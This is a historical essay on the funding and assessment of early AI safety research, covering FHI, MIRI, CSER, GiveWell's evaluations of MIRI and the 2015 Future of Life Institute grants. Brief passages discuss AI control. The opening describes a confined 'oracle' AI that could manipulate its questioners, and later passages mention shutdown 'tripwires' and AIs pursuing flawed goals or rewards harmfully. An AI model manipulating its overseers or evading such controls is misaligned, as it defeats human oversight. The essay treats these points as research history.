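Armstrong and Bostrom also worked on confining AI. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* describes their 2012 proposal for an "oracle", a physically isolated AI that could only answer questions. It could still affect the world by subtly manipulating the people who consulted it. Armstrong has suggested limiting the length of conversations, banning some questions, and instructing the oracle to keep certain indirect signs of human survival steady, such as the number of people crossing the street in Tokyo.

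To find out when such precautions might be needed, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI researchers about when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. GiveWell noted that many respondents saw a 10% chance of this within ten years. Sandberg's main conclusion from FHI's surveys of this kind is that experts agreed on very little, and he doubts that their individual or average forecasts were accurate.

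FHI's turn to AI began before its second Martin grant, which it secured in 2011 for research on future technologies. Bostrom had started his book two years earlier, and the first AI conference took place in January 2011. The grant helped the work expand. Müller, who was responsible for much of the success of the AI conferences, joined FHI because of the programme it funded. Sandberg doesn't say which money paid for Armstrong and Dewey.

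### How much of FHI's budget was for AI safety

Even after FHI turned towards AI safety, it spent much of its time on other subjects. The technology programme also supported Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that automation might threaten 47% of jobs. Their study deals with AI as a cause of unemployment rather than catastrophe. Job titles don't show how much of the research was on AI safety, because Armstrong, whom FHI had hired to work on it, also published a paper with Sandberg in 2013 on how a civilisation might spread between galaxies.

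A rough upper limit on FHI's AI safety spending in 2013 is £475,000, its £700,000 budget minus Amlin's £225,000. That was about $740,000 at that year's exchange rate. MIRI spent $702,000 in the same year, including outreach and administration. Although FHI had the larger budget, it probably spent less than MIRI on AI safety, because the $740,000 also had to pay for research on jobs, other existential risks and extraterrestrial life.

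A better estimate would need records of how each researcher spent their working time or what each donor asked for. Sandberg mentions one project explicitly labelled as AI safety, the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety, but gives no amount for it. He also doesn't name the donor of the £225,000, so it is unclear whether that money belonged to the initiative.

### Start-up money in Cambridge and Stanford

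The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Cambridge centre, CSER, and launched it publicly in November 2012. At the time it had famous supporters but no premises or long-term funding.

Tallinn initially provided close to $200,000, according to Popular Science, about twice what he gave MIRI in its fundraising year from March 2013. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, written nine months after the launch, his gift would pay for lectures, workshops, public outreach and staff time for grant applications. It would also buy part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from FHI, which would use the money to hire part-time replacements. Some of Tallinn's gift to Cambridge would therefore pass to Oxford, and adding the two institutes' incomes would count that part twice.

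Very little of this was money for research. In January 2013, CSER and FHI applied together to the European Research Council to fund a five-year research programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The application passed the first two rounds but apparently failed, since Sandberg's account of FHI's major grants doesn't include it. GiveWell still had no budget figure for CSER in 2015.

Tallinn's gift is also hard to classify. CSER's researchers came to study climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons as well as AI. Tallinn told Popular Science that the other risks were "really just gateway drugs", which would draw in people who might then take AI seriously. Most of the $200,000 therefore counts as AI safety funding if it is classified by his purpose, but only part of it does if it is classified by the work it paid for.

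GiveWell had no revenue or budget figure for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study either. Knowing its founding sum would add little to an estimate of AI safety funding in 2014, because the study was new and loss of control was only one of its eighteen topics.

### Public money for related research

These accounts suggest that governments funded almost no AI safety research in the narrow sense. MIRI received no grants in its fundraising year from March 2013, and Sandberg's list of FHI's funding sources includes no public body. In 2015, Elon Musk was the only funder that GiveWell named for the whole field.

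FHI's researchers tried to use the EU enhancement project as cover for work on their main questions, so the EU may have unintentionally paid for a little research on existential risk. The European Research Council took the 2013 application seriously enough to put it through two rounds. Public funders don't seem to have had a rule against the subject, though few people had asked them to fund it.

The claim is plainly false for AI safety research in the broad sense, because the US military's DARPA was paying for mathematical proofs that software is secure. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* comes from a meeting for possible applicants on 21 February 2012. A trade-press article in Security Affairs, *DARPA HACMS program for a software without pervasive vulnerability*, describes a four-year effort with an estimated cost of $60 million, though the final cost may have been different.

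The programme dealt with computers built into other machines. DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study of the programme's results, mentions pacemakers, insulin pumps, aircraft and satellites, many of which now connect to networks where attackers can reach them. Fixing a flaw afterwards is expensive because changing an aircraft's control software usually means certifying the whole aircraft again, and the fix may create new weaknesses. DARPA therefore wanted software that its makers could prove correct in advance. According to the case study, the new software was installed in an unmanned Little Bird helicopter to protect it from hacking.

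In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research promised $7.5 million over five years for research on moral reasoning in robots (Tucker, 2014, *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*). The money went to researchers at Tufts, Brown, Yale and Georgetown universities and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Paul Bello, who directed the Navy's cognitive science programme, said that even unarmed robots might face moral decisions. A rescue robot at a disaster might have to choose whom to evacuate first.

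The team planned to study how people represent moral rules and then build similar reasoning into robots. Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots* describes a system with several levels. The first and fastest would only flag that a situation raised a moral question. The next would combine deduction with analogy, and higher levels would use slower reasoning in more expressive logics. The robot would also be able to justify its decisions to people in English.

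Noel Sharkey, a robotics expert and critic of armed drones, told Tucker that the result would not be a moral robot. He argued that a machine might follow its designer's rules but would not care about them or know what suffering is. He also worried that the military might extend such a system to weapons that select human targets on their own.

These sums are large compared with the budgets of MIRI and FHI, but much of the money came after 2014. If DARPA's programme began in mid-2012 and spent evenly, it would have spent about $37 million by the end of 2014. The Navy's grant would have contributed less than $1 million by then. DARPA's spending would still be more than three times the roughly $11 million that MIRI's donors (from 2010 to 2014) and FHI's listed funders (from 2006 to 2014) together gave.

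The narrow definition excludes both projects because neither aimed to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. DARPA wanted to stop outsiders from taking over a machine. Bostrom's paperclip factory example involves no intruder, and proving that the factory's software follows its specification would not help if the specification itself is flawed. Secure software might still be useful for confining a dangerous AI, which is one reason Russell and colleagues included security in their research priorities.

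The Navy's project was closer to Friendly AI. Both aimed to give machines good standards of behaviour, but the Navy's project was concerned with robots in hospitals, rescues and military operations rather than a machine that could redesign itself. A 2015 paper from the project discussed how a robot could appropriately reject a person's instructions, whereas researchers worried about superintelligence were trying to make sure that a machine would accept correction. The two literatures soon began to overlap, and by 2017 members of the Tufts team were writing about "value alignment", the problem of giving AI systems the values people want them to have.

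## Assessments of the institutes by a prospective funder, 2011 to 2017

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell spent years considering whether to recommend MIRI and published his reasons for refusing. His assessments are better evidence of how the institute looked to outsiders than the gifts of its larger donors, most of whom came to it through Yudkowsky's writing. He was later a leader of Open Philanthropy when it gave MIRI millions of dollars.

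Karnofsky took the danger from AI seriously from the start. In a June 2010 blog post, GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think giving to the Singularity Institute was a strong way to do good, though he planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit and was open to changing his mind.

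### The conversations of 2011

In February 2011, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellows programme, and his colleagues. The institute's president, Michael Vassar, had referred him to Murray. Karnofsky told them that he shared many of their most controversial beliefs, including that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a friendly one would do enormous good if someone built it first. But he doubted that the institute's work would help to bring this about.

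Because he knew little about AI research, he looked at how better-informed people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the experts he knew personally tended to disagree for the same reasons he did. Many impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

Karnofsky also wanted to see achievements that an outsider could recognise, such as patents or successful products. He argued that if the staff really had rare insights into intelligence, they should be able to produce a better speech-recognition or translation program along the way, which would earn money and test those insights. The staff replied that publishing knowledge useful for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) might help someone else build an unfriendly one first. Karnofsky doubted that this risk outweighed the benefits.

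Both sides rejected a popular argument that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky called this "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money from someone by promising an enormous but very improbable reward.

The staff had no immediate plans for using more money, although they thought that a full project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky concluded that they were not yet asking GiveWell to recommend them to new donors. He was less sure what to tell existing donors, and asked whether the institute was, in stockbrokers' terms, a "hold", which they should keep supporting, or a "sell".

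Karnofsky learned from the staff that Jaan Tallinn supported them, and arranged to speak to Tallinn. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part in the call on 10 May. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the transcript together and continued the discussion by email.

Tallinn said he knew only a limited amount about the institute's research. He thought its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem. He hoped it would develop practical tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to behave unexpectedly.

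Karnofsky thought it was far too early for this research, and compared it to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who would look for a cure even at a bad time for research.

Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei objected that the comparison assumed too much understanding of the situation. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look so different from what people expected that their attempts to defuse it would set it off. He found the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they would most likely not apply to what happened.

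Even Tallinn, a donor and one of the institute's main supporters, thought it seemed to have enough money for what it was doing. He saw more funding as a way to widen the search for answers. The institute's staff had told Karnofsky much the same thing three months earlier.

### Karnofsky's objections to the research

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, where many of the institute's supporters would see it. GiveWell's staff agreed that they should not recommend the institute, but the detailed arguments were his alone. By then he had read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality and talked at length with the institute's supporters.

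He had three main objections to the research. The first was that an AI designed to be friendly would be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligent machine with a formal argument that its goals were good, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. If the institute switched the machine on, he still put the chance of a disaster above 90%. He thought the designers might have captured their values wrongly, or the machine might have a mistaken picture of the world, and the designers would have been unable to learn from experiments.

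He supported this with a comparison to cryptography by Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter. Cryptographers had spent decades learning to prove their systems secure, yet they still sometimes found that a proof was wrong or that its definition of security was flawed. Proving that an AI is friendly seemed harder, and researchers would not have decades to refine their methods.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. Both a tool and an "agent" use data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool reports the action and its likely results to the user, who decides what to do. Programmers can usually keep the calculation separate from the action, so Karnofsky expected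 tools to be the normal form of advanced AI. People could then use them to study how to make agents safe.

He had first raised this idea in his emails with Tallinn, who thanked him for a scenario he hadn't considered. Tallinn then argued that such a tool would be unstable, because anyone could attach a simple program that carried out its answers. The program might, for example, repeatedly query the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky was more worried about a person deliberately using the tool to gain power, a danger that research on friendliness would do little to prevent.

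Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute was preparing for a very specific future. He thought specialised programs might change the world, or improve people's understanding of AI, so much that earlier theories became useless. He saw an over 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. He therefore thought the institute's work would probably not affect the risk of extinction. If it did, he expected it to increase the risk by encouraging people to build agents.

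Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, replied separately. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) thanked Karnofsky for his "helpfully-meant" criticism and discussed only tool AI. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) answered the rest of the post and quoted some of Yudkowsky's arguments.

Yudkowsky argued that building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent. Both would need to model the world, for instance, and to identify the human user within that model. He also thought Karnofsky was wrong to treat tools as an obvious solution that the institute had overlooked. Other experts had proposed many different solutions that they considered obvious, and the leading AI textbook discussed the risks for three and a half pages without mentioning this one.

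Muehlhauser pointed out that agents would be more powerful than tools, so people would have a strong incentive to build them. He argued that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument in his post. He wrote that a team reckless enough to race for power would be unlikely to slow down and apply a theory of friendliness, so the right protection against it was security rather than theory.

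Muehlhauser agreed that friendly AI would be extremely hard to build, but thought not trying would be worse. He also conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague. He responded to the worry that its theories would become obsolete by describing its purpose more broadly than Karnofsky had. The institute wanted to employ experts on how mathematical systems affect the things people value, and their job would include judging which research was likely to stay relevant.

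Karnofsky replied that a broader purpose would make the institute harder to hold to account. A donor can check whether a group has made progress on one well-defined problem. If the group promises to do whatever will reduce the risk from AI, the donor has to rely much more on the quality of its people.

### His objections to the organisation

Karnofsky saw little evidence that the institute's people were capable. He saw no qualifications or achievements that suited them to understanding the main problems of AI or coordinating the building of friendly AI. He took the weakness of their published arguments as evidence against their competence, because raising awareness of AI risk was one of their main goals.

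The lack of impressive endorsements still bothered Karnofsky. Supporters had pointed to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had found no public statement by either man endorsing the institute's specific claims. After watching them speak at Summits, he suspected that they disagreed with those claims. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. If Karnofsky was right, Thiel's large gifts can't be counted as an informed judgement in favour of friendly AI research.

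Muehlhauser accepted most of this criticism and said the institute hadn't tried very hard to win endorsements. He thought the leading textbook's pages on AI risk, which discussed Yudkowsky's work, were better evidence of recognition than a celebrity's support.

Karnofsky also complained that the institute avoided tests of its own ability. The only measures he had found by which it was willing to be judged were simple tasks, such as designing a website, and vague aims, such as publishing more papers. Muehlhauser replied that developing commercial products would distract the staff from their mission and that nobody can get quick feedback on forecasts about the next 30 years. But he admitted that FHI did similar long-range work and had many more peer-reviewed publications.

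Karnofsky also complained that the staff and their supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays and disagreed with very little in them, but he thought that writing good essays about rationality didn't prove someone was rational, just as writing good essays about basketball wouldn't prove someone could play. He worried that people who thought themselves unusually rational would blame their critics' reasoning when they failed to persuade those critics, instead of improving their own arguments.

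Muehlhauser thought that rationality was only a weak predictor of worldly success, so a lack of impressive achievements did not prove much. But he agreed that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality. He wrote that the institute's leaders had at many times been "pretty irrational about organizational development".

The institute also seemed to spend little time on its stated goal. Karnofsky saw staff writing posts for LessWrong, training people in rationality and, in Yudkowsky's case, working on popular books, while publishing few papers for a staff of that size. Muehlhauser said the institute had deliberately focused on building a movement. He said it needed at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of talented mathematicians who cared about the problem before it could assemble a research team.

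Finally, Karnofsky said he had seen no satisfactory public explanation of the 2009 theft. Muehlhauser answered that courts had ordered two former employees to repay everything they had stolen, and that the institute had so far recovered several thousand dollars.

Muehlhauser was even more critical of the old management in the comments beneath Karnofsky's post, and concluded that lack of money had not been the obstacle. He had no management experience when he took over, but he found that books and experienced advisers could solve almost every problem. A beginner's guide for non-profits explained how to set up a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, none of which the institute had managed in its first eleven years. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

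Yudkowsky partly disagreed. He said he had lacked the ability to run the institute and knew it, and that the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. But he thought donations had mattered because they kept the institute going until it could risk paying Muehlhauser.

These admissions are strong evidence that the institute had been badly run, since both men worked there and were still asking for donations. Muehlhauser had some reason to stress past failures, because they made his reforms look better. But he said he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate when he arrived as an intern in 2011, and that others there had felt the same.

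### The advice to withhold money

Karnofsky advised donors not to give to the institute for the time being. He thought it should have some funding, but probably less than it had, and that withholding money would give it a reason to improve. People who wanted to reduce existential risk could instead put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account held by a charity that later passes the money to causes the donor recommends. He listed several things that might change his mind, including better achievements and endorsements, and promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies.

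Muehlhauser argued that reforming the institute would be easier than starting a new one. The existing institute had already gathered donors, supporters and staff, and had learned how to work on a subject that many people associated with science fiction and apocalyptic religion. He also warned that a charity might ignore a donor's wishes about a donor-advised fund, but withdrew this point after Karnofsky named some large providers.

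Donors as a whole did not follow Karnofsky's advice, and contributions doubled between 2011 and 2013. They might have risen faster without his criticism, but McCaleb's unexpected gift in 2013 makes the trend hard to interpret.

The institute did change in ways he had wanted. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) announced a "recent shift in focus from 'movement-building' to technical research". The institute had also moved its rationality training to CFAR and sold the Summit. Its revenue in 2012 was $1.6 million, well short of the few million dollars a year that Muehlhauser had said a research team would need.

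These changes were not all due to Karnofsky's criticism. Muehlhauser had become executive director six months before the post appeared, and the institute was already planning to separate its rationality training. When Muehlhauser saw a draft, he told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly, and that he was working on both kinds. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour and expected some improvement. The criticism may have added to the pressure for reform, but it is mainly useful as a description of the institute at the time.

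### From one institute to the whole field

Karnofsky kept in touch with the institute after refusing to recommend it. In the transcript of Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he asked what each staff member was doing. Muehlhauser's answers included workshops, trial projects in outreach and research, and a first attempt at writing grant applications.

The two sides still disagreed about which dangers mattered. In *Conversation on existential risk* (January 2014), Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky discussed whether a funder should concentrate on threats to humanity's entire future. Karnofsky preferred the wider category of global catastrophic risks, which includes disasters that humanity would survive. He had already rejected the claim that the vast number of possible future people made existential risk more important than everything else. He could therefore support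 work on AI without accepting all of MIRI's reasons for it.

GiveWell then tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had paid so little attention to the subject. It interviewed three senior academics in 2014: Tom Mitchell on 19 February, Stuart Russell on 28 February and Tom Dietterich on 28 April. Mitchell had sat on the 2008–09 AAAI panel.

Russell shared Bostrom's concern about badly specified goals. He told GiveWell that nobody knew how to write down a goal for an AI without risking that the AI would make unacceptable decisions. Researchers could train the AI with rewards instead, but they would still have to define which behavior to reward. The AI might pursue the reward in harmful ways, just as it might pursue a flawed written goal.

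GiveWell paused its investigation when it heard about a conference on the subject planned for January 2015. After the conference, which GiveWell attended, many leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI robust and beneficial. Russell, Dietterich and Mitchell signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of modern machine learning.

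The letter mattered to GiveWell because Karnofsky had earlier given so much weight to the silence of experts. GiveWell was unsure how many signatories worried specifically about losing control of AI. It reasoned that if they did, their concern was a reason to take the problem more seriously, and if they didn't, they had signed without studying the question closely, which suggested that the people best placed to examine the risk weren't doing so.

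This reasoning has a weakness, because GiveWell would have treated either answer as a reason for concern. However, GiveWell had also looked for people with sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risk. It contacted senior computer scientists and read a long online debate about Bostrom's book, and found the objections largely unconvincing. It agreed with Russell that many critics were attacking a weaker argument about machines that become conscious and turn evil, not the argument about machines that faithfully pursue a flawed goal.

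### The 2015 report on AI risk

GiveWell published these conclusions in its August 2015 overview, which it described as shallow and less thoroughly researched than its usual recommendations. Of the five groups listed, only FHI and MIRI were old enough to have budget figures, each about $1 million a year. Few machine-learning experts were working on the problem, which made the field more attractive to a funder looking for neglected causes.

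GiveWell worried that work done in 2015 might prove redundant. It thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and that researchers closer to the time would understand the problem better and do the most important work. Karnofsky had raised much the same objection with Tallinn in 2011, when he made his comparison to Facebook.

GiveWell now had several answers to this objection. Powerful AI might arrive sooner, as many respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey thought possible. A research field also takes a long time to grow, so a funder who waited until the danger was obvious might find nobody ready to work on it. And some of the research would be useful earlier, because it overlapped with work on problems such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment.

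None of these answers proves that early work will help. GiveWell had not checked the survey's forecasts and thought that doing so would be hard. The overlap with nearer problems would make the money less likely to be wasted, but it is not evidence that the work would prevent a catastrophe. The argument about growing a field is stronger because it applies even if the first research results are useless.

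GiveWell did not simply adopt MIRI's research programme. It noted that MIRI used more mathematics, formal logic and philosophy than most work in machine learning. Its two scientific advisers, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, suggested problems closer to ordinary machine learning:

- getting systems to learn people's values, so that programmers don't have to write them out by hand
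- making systems better at recognising when they might be wrong
- making their decisions easier for people to understand
- keeping them reliable when conditions change
- improving their user interfaces

Amodei also thought that the misuse of advanced AI by governments or other groups was one of the most serious and least studied dangers. GiveWell said that MIRI and FHI had not made it a major focus.

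Some of the people who contributed to GiveWell's assessments knew one another and the institute well. Amodei joined the 2011 call with Tallinn, commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 post, and reviewed and approved parts of the overview in 2015. Nick Beckstead also commented on the draft of Karnofsky's post. By July 2012, according to Muehlhauser, Beckstead had helped the institute outline a paper on the case for working on AI risk. He later interviewed FHI's administrator about its budget, and GiveWell used his notes.

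By August 2015 Muehlhauser was a research analyst at GiveWell. GiveWell disclosed this when it recommended his collection of replies to common objections, which it said he had not written as part of his job. It agreed with much of his analysis but had not examined it closely.

These connections make it harder to treat GiveWell's change of view as fully independent confirmation of the institute's ideas, because some of the same people supplied the arguments and helped to judge them. These people did not always favour the institute, though. Amodei had criticised its central concepts in 2011, and the research he and Steinhardt recommended in 2015 was quite different from MIRI's. GiveWell also published its reasons and named its advisers, so readers could judge the arguments for themselves.

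### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy had outside experts review MIRI's papers in 2016 and still had strong reservations about the research. It nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000 that year for general support, according to Timelines Wiki. The grant was a little over half of what MIRI had spent in 2014, and MIRI could decide how to use it.

In the same year, Scott Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers published a paper on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy consulted thought highly of the paper, which was one reason Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant of $3.75 million in 2017. That grant equalled about three-quarters of all donations to the institute from 2010 to 2014.

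The favorable review answered one of Karnofsky's earlier complaints, that the institute had produced little that impressed qualified outsiders. But it was one researcher's opinion of one piece of work, and it did not show whether such mathematics would make advanced AI safer.

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had changed his mind about the importance of risks from advanced AI. He had already called the risks enormous in 2010, so part of what changed was the priority he gave them. In 2012 he had expected early theoretical work to be irrelevant and had advised donors to wait. By 2015 GiveWell, the organisation he co-founded, considered the shortage of researchers a reason to start funding the field. GiveWell still cited his 2012 post on the chance that AI tools would come before AI agents.

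## The 2015 grants competition and its evaluation

Before 2015, an academic who wanted to study AI safety had almost nowhere to apply for money. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the field's first open grants competition, funded mostly by Elon Musk. About 300 researchers and teams applied, and 37 won awards.

### The conference, the letter and Musk's gift

Jaan Tallinn founded FLI with the physicist Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. They launched it at MIT in May 2014. Its mission covered new technologies in general, and CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) lists a genetics professor and a biotechnology expert among the launch speakers.

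The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part and Tallinn paid for the whole event. The organisers kept it private until it was over. To encourage frank discussion, they admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The guests included Musk, Tom Dietterich and all three founders of DeepMind, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a LessWrong post.

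The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) collaborated with the organisers, and its *Organizer / technical agenda author* (2015) credits an FHI staff member with writing the technical agenda, the research priorities document that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published as a paper.

FLI released the document alongside the open letter that had impressed GiveWell. The signatories argued that the success of AI research had made work on these priorities timely. More than 8,600 people had signed the letter by the end of the year.

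On 15 January, CSER (2015) announced that Musk, one of its advisers, was giving $10 million for a research programme that FLI would run. Musk said he was giving the money because leading AI researchers had said safety was important.

### From 300 applications to 37 awards

The Future of Life Institute planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's gift in the first round and keep $4 million for whichever areas looked most promising afterwards. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered small teams project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and offered centre grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million for new research centres on AI policy.

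Applicants had to aim to make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still help if AI became far more capable than it was then, but it also accepted work on nearer-term problems whose solutions might be first steps toward that. It also invited proposals on liability law, autonomous weapons and unemployment, so the competition covered much more than AI safety research in the narrow sense.

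FLI wanted to fund research that other funders would not, and told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of academic computer science, or for DARPA. Applicants could be from any country and did not need academic credentials. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, publicised the call.

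The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) and its rules set out a quick process:

- 22 January: FLI published the request for proposals.
- 1 March: applicants for project grants submitted summaries of 300 to 500 words, with a draft budget.
- About 21 March: after a first review, FLI planned to invite the best applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages.
- 17 May: full proposals were due, and outside experts reviewed them confidentially.
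- Late June: a panel met to rank the proposals and adjust their budgets.
- 1 July: FLI announced the winners.
- 1 September: the grants began. The longest would run until August 2018.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded 37 of 300 applicants (12%). It announced awards of $7.1 million, or 6.8% of the $105 million requested. The individual awards in its annual report add up to $6.70 million, and a later FLI page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a total of $6.5 million. Both of these lower totals are still more than 6% of the amount requested.

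The competition funded a smaller share of the money requested than of the applicants because the average award, about $181,000, was smaller than the average request, about $350,000. Without the one centre grant, the average award falls to about $145,000.

Musk's $6 million would not have covered all these awards. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that Howie Lempel, the organisation's programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei and concluded that FLI would have to reject several promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to add at least $1 million. It settled on $1,186,000 at the panel meeting in June, enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed in its strongest group.

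Open Philanthropy also influenced the selection. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten of them advanced, and four of those won grants.

The sums were large for a field in which MIRI and FHI together had annual budgets of about $2.2 million. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, of which 89%, or about $2.6 million, went to research grants, mostly as first instalments. Tegmark said in an interview published the day after the announcement that all investment so far had been about making AI systems more intelligent (Malay Mail, 2015). He was exaggerating, since donors had supported MIRI for 15 years, but Open Philanthropy did consider the competition the first explicit attempt to fund mainstream academics to work on AI safety.

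### How the rules shaped the research

FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, which made short projects awkward to fund. Suppose the panel had chosen projects costing $2 million in the first year, including $500,000 for one-year projects. FLI would then have had $500,000 of Musk's money unassigned in each of the next two years, and would have awarded only $5 million of the $6 million.

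Open Philanthropy's contribution could pay for short projects without this problem. Its staff also asked some applicants to spread one or two years of funding over a longer period, and many agreed. Lempel helped design the final budgets for several grants. The condition therefore favoured research that could proceed slowly on a small yearly income.

Winners also could not count on funding for the full three years. FLI issued multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants, and its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) warned that a committee would probably reduce some awards and end others after reading the yearly progress reports. This let FLI drop failing projects, but some researchers found it harder to plan hiring and get their universities to approve it.

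FLI also limited overheads, the charge that a university adds to a grant for buildings and administration, to 15%. At a university that normally adds 50% to direct costs, research costing $217,000 would need about $326,000 from an ordinary funder but only $250,000 from FLI. The cap let the same money fund more research, provided the university accepted it. Some applicants did not know whether or when they should negotiate the cap with their institutions.

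FLI pushed hardest for smaller budgets between the two rounds. It emailed the finalists that it expected $250,000 projects to succeed much more often than $500,000 ones, and $100,000 projects to do better still, and urged them to do "whatever you can to lower your project's budget". FLI reasoned that reviewers with many good proposals would prefer several small projects to a few large ones, and that winners could apply for more money later.

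The awards fit this advice. Of the 32 project grants, 11 were for $100,000 or less, and half were for $125,000 or less. The largest was $342,727, well below the $500,000 mentioned in the original call.

Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets, the length of the proposals and the limited money available had made applying less worthwhile. Several applicants told its staff they were considering withdrawing. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suggested this might partly explain why the winners included little work on deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that was then transforming AI.

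Only two of the winners' plain-language summaries mention deep learning. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech received $121,642 to predict when a deep network would be wrong, and Kaj Sotala received $20,000 to study whether AI could learn concepts as people do. Together they won about 2% of the money.

The explanation is much less certain, because Open Philanthropy never had the chance to ask applicants why they withdrew. Rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether deep-learning researchers withdrew, were rejected or never applied. Some may have had easier ways to fund their work.

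### What the money paid for

FLI had expected to spend about 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. Judging by the project summaries, about 60% went to computer science and 26% to policy and strategy. Law, ethics and economics together received about 7%, and education and meetings received another 7%. Some projects fit more than one category, so these shares are approximate.

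The awards below give an idea of the range:

| Lead researcher | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A joint Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | AI that learns what people value by observing them | $342,727 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Mathematical models of AI that accepts correction | $250,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | AI that notices when a situation is unfamiliar | $200,000 |
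| Michael Wellman, Michigan | Trading algorithms that could destabilise markets | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control over autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | Tax policy for a highly automated economy | $76,318 |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | AI Impacts, a project on the future of AI | $49,310 |

Bostrom's centre received more than a fifth of the grant money. Researchers at FHI and CSER would develop policies for governments and companies to adopt before AI surpassed people in most important abilities. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) valued the grant at £1 million and predicted that it would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI.

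The grant to AI Impacts was at the other end of the scale. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that it and another $8,700 from FHI would pay for only one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

Russell's project addressed the problem of badly specified goals with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers people's goals from their behaviour. But people often fail to get what they want. The project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives the example that an AI should not conclude from the lack of a cure for cancer that people don't care about curing it. Russell's team planned to model the person and the machine as partners in a game and to account for the limits on how well either could reason.

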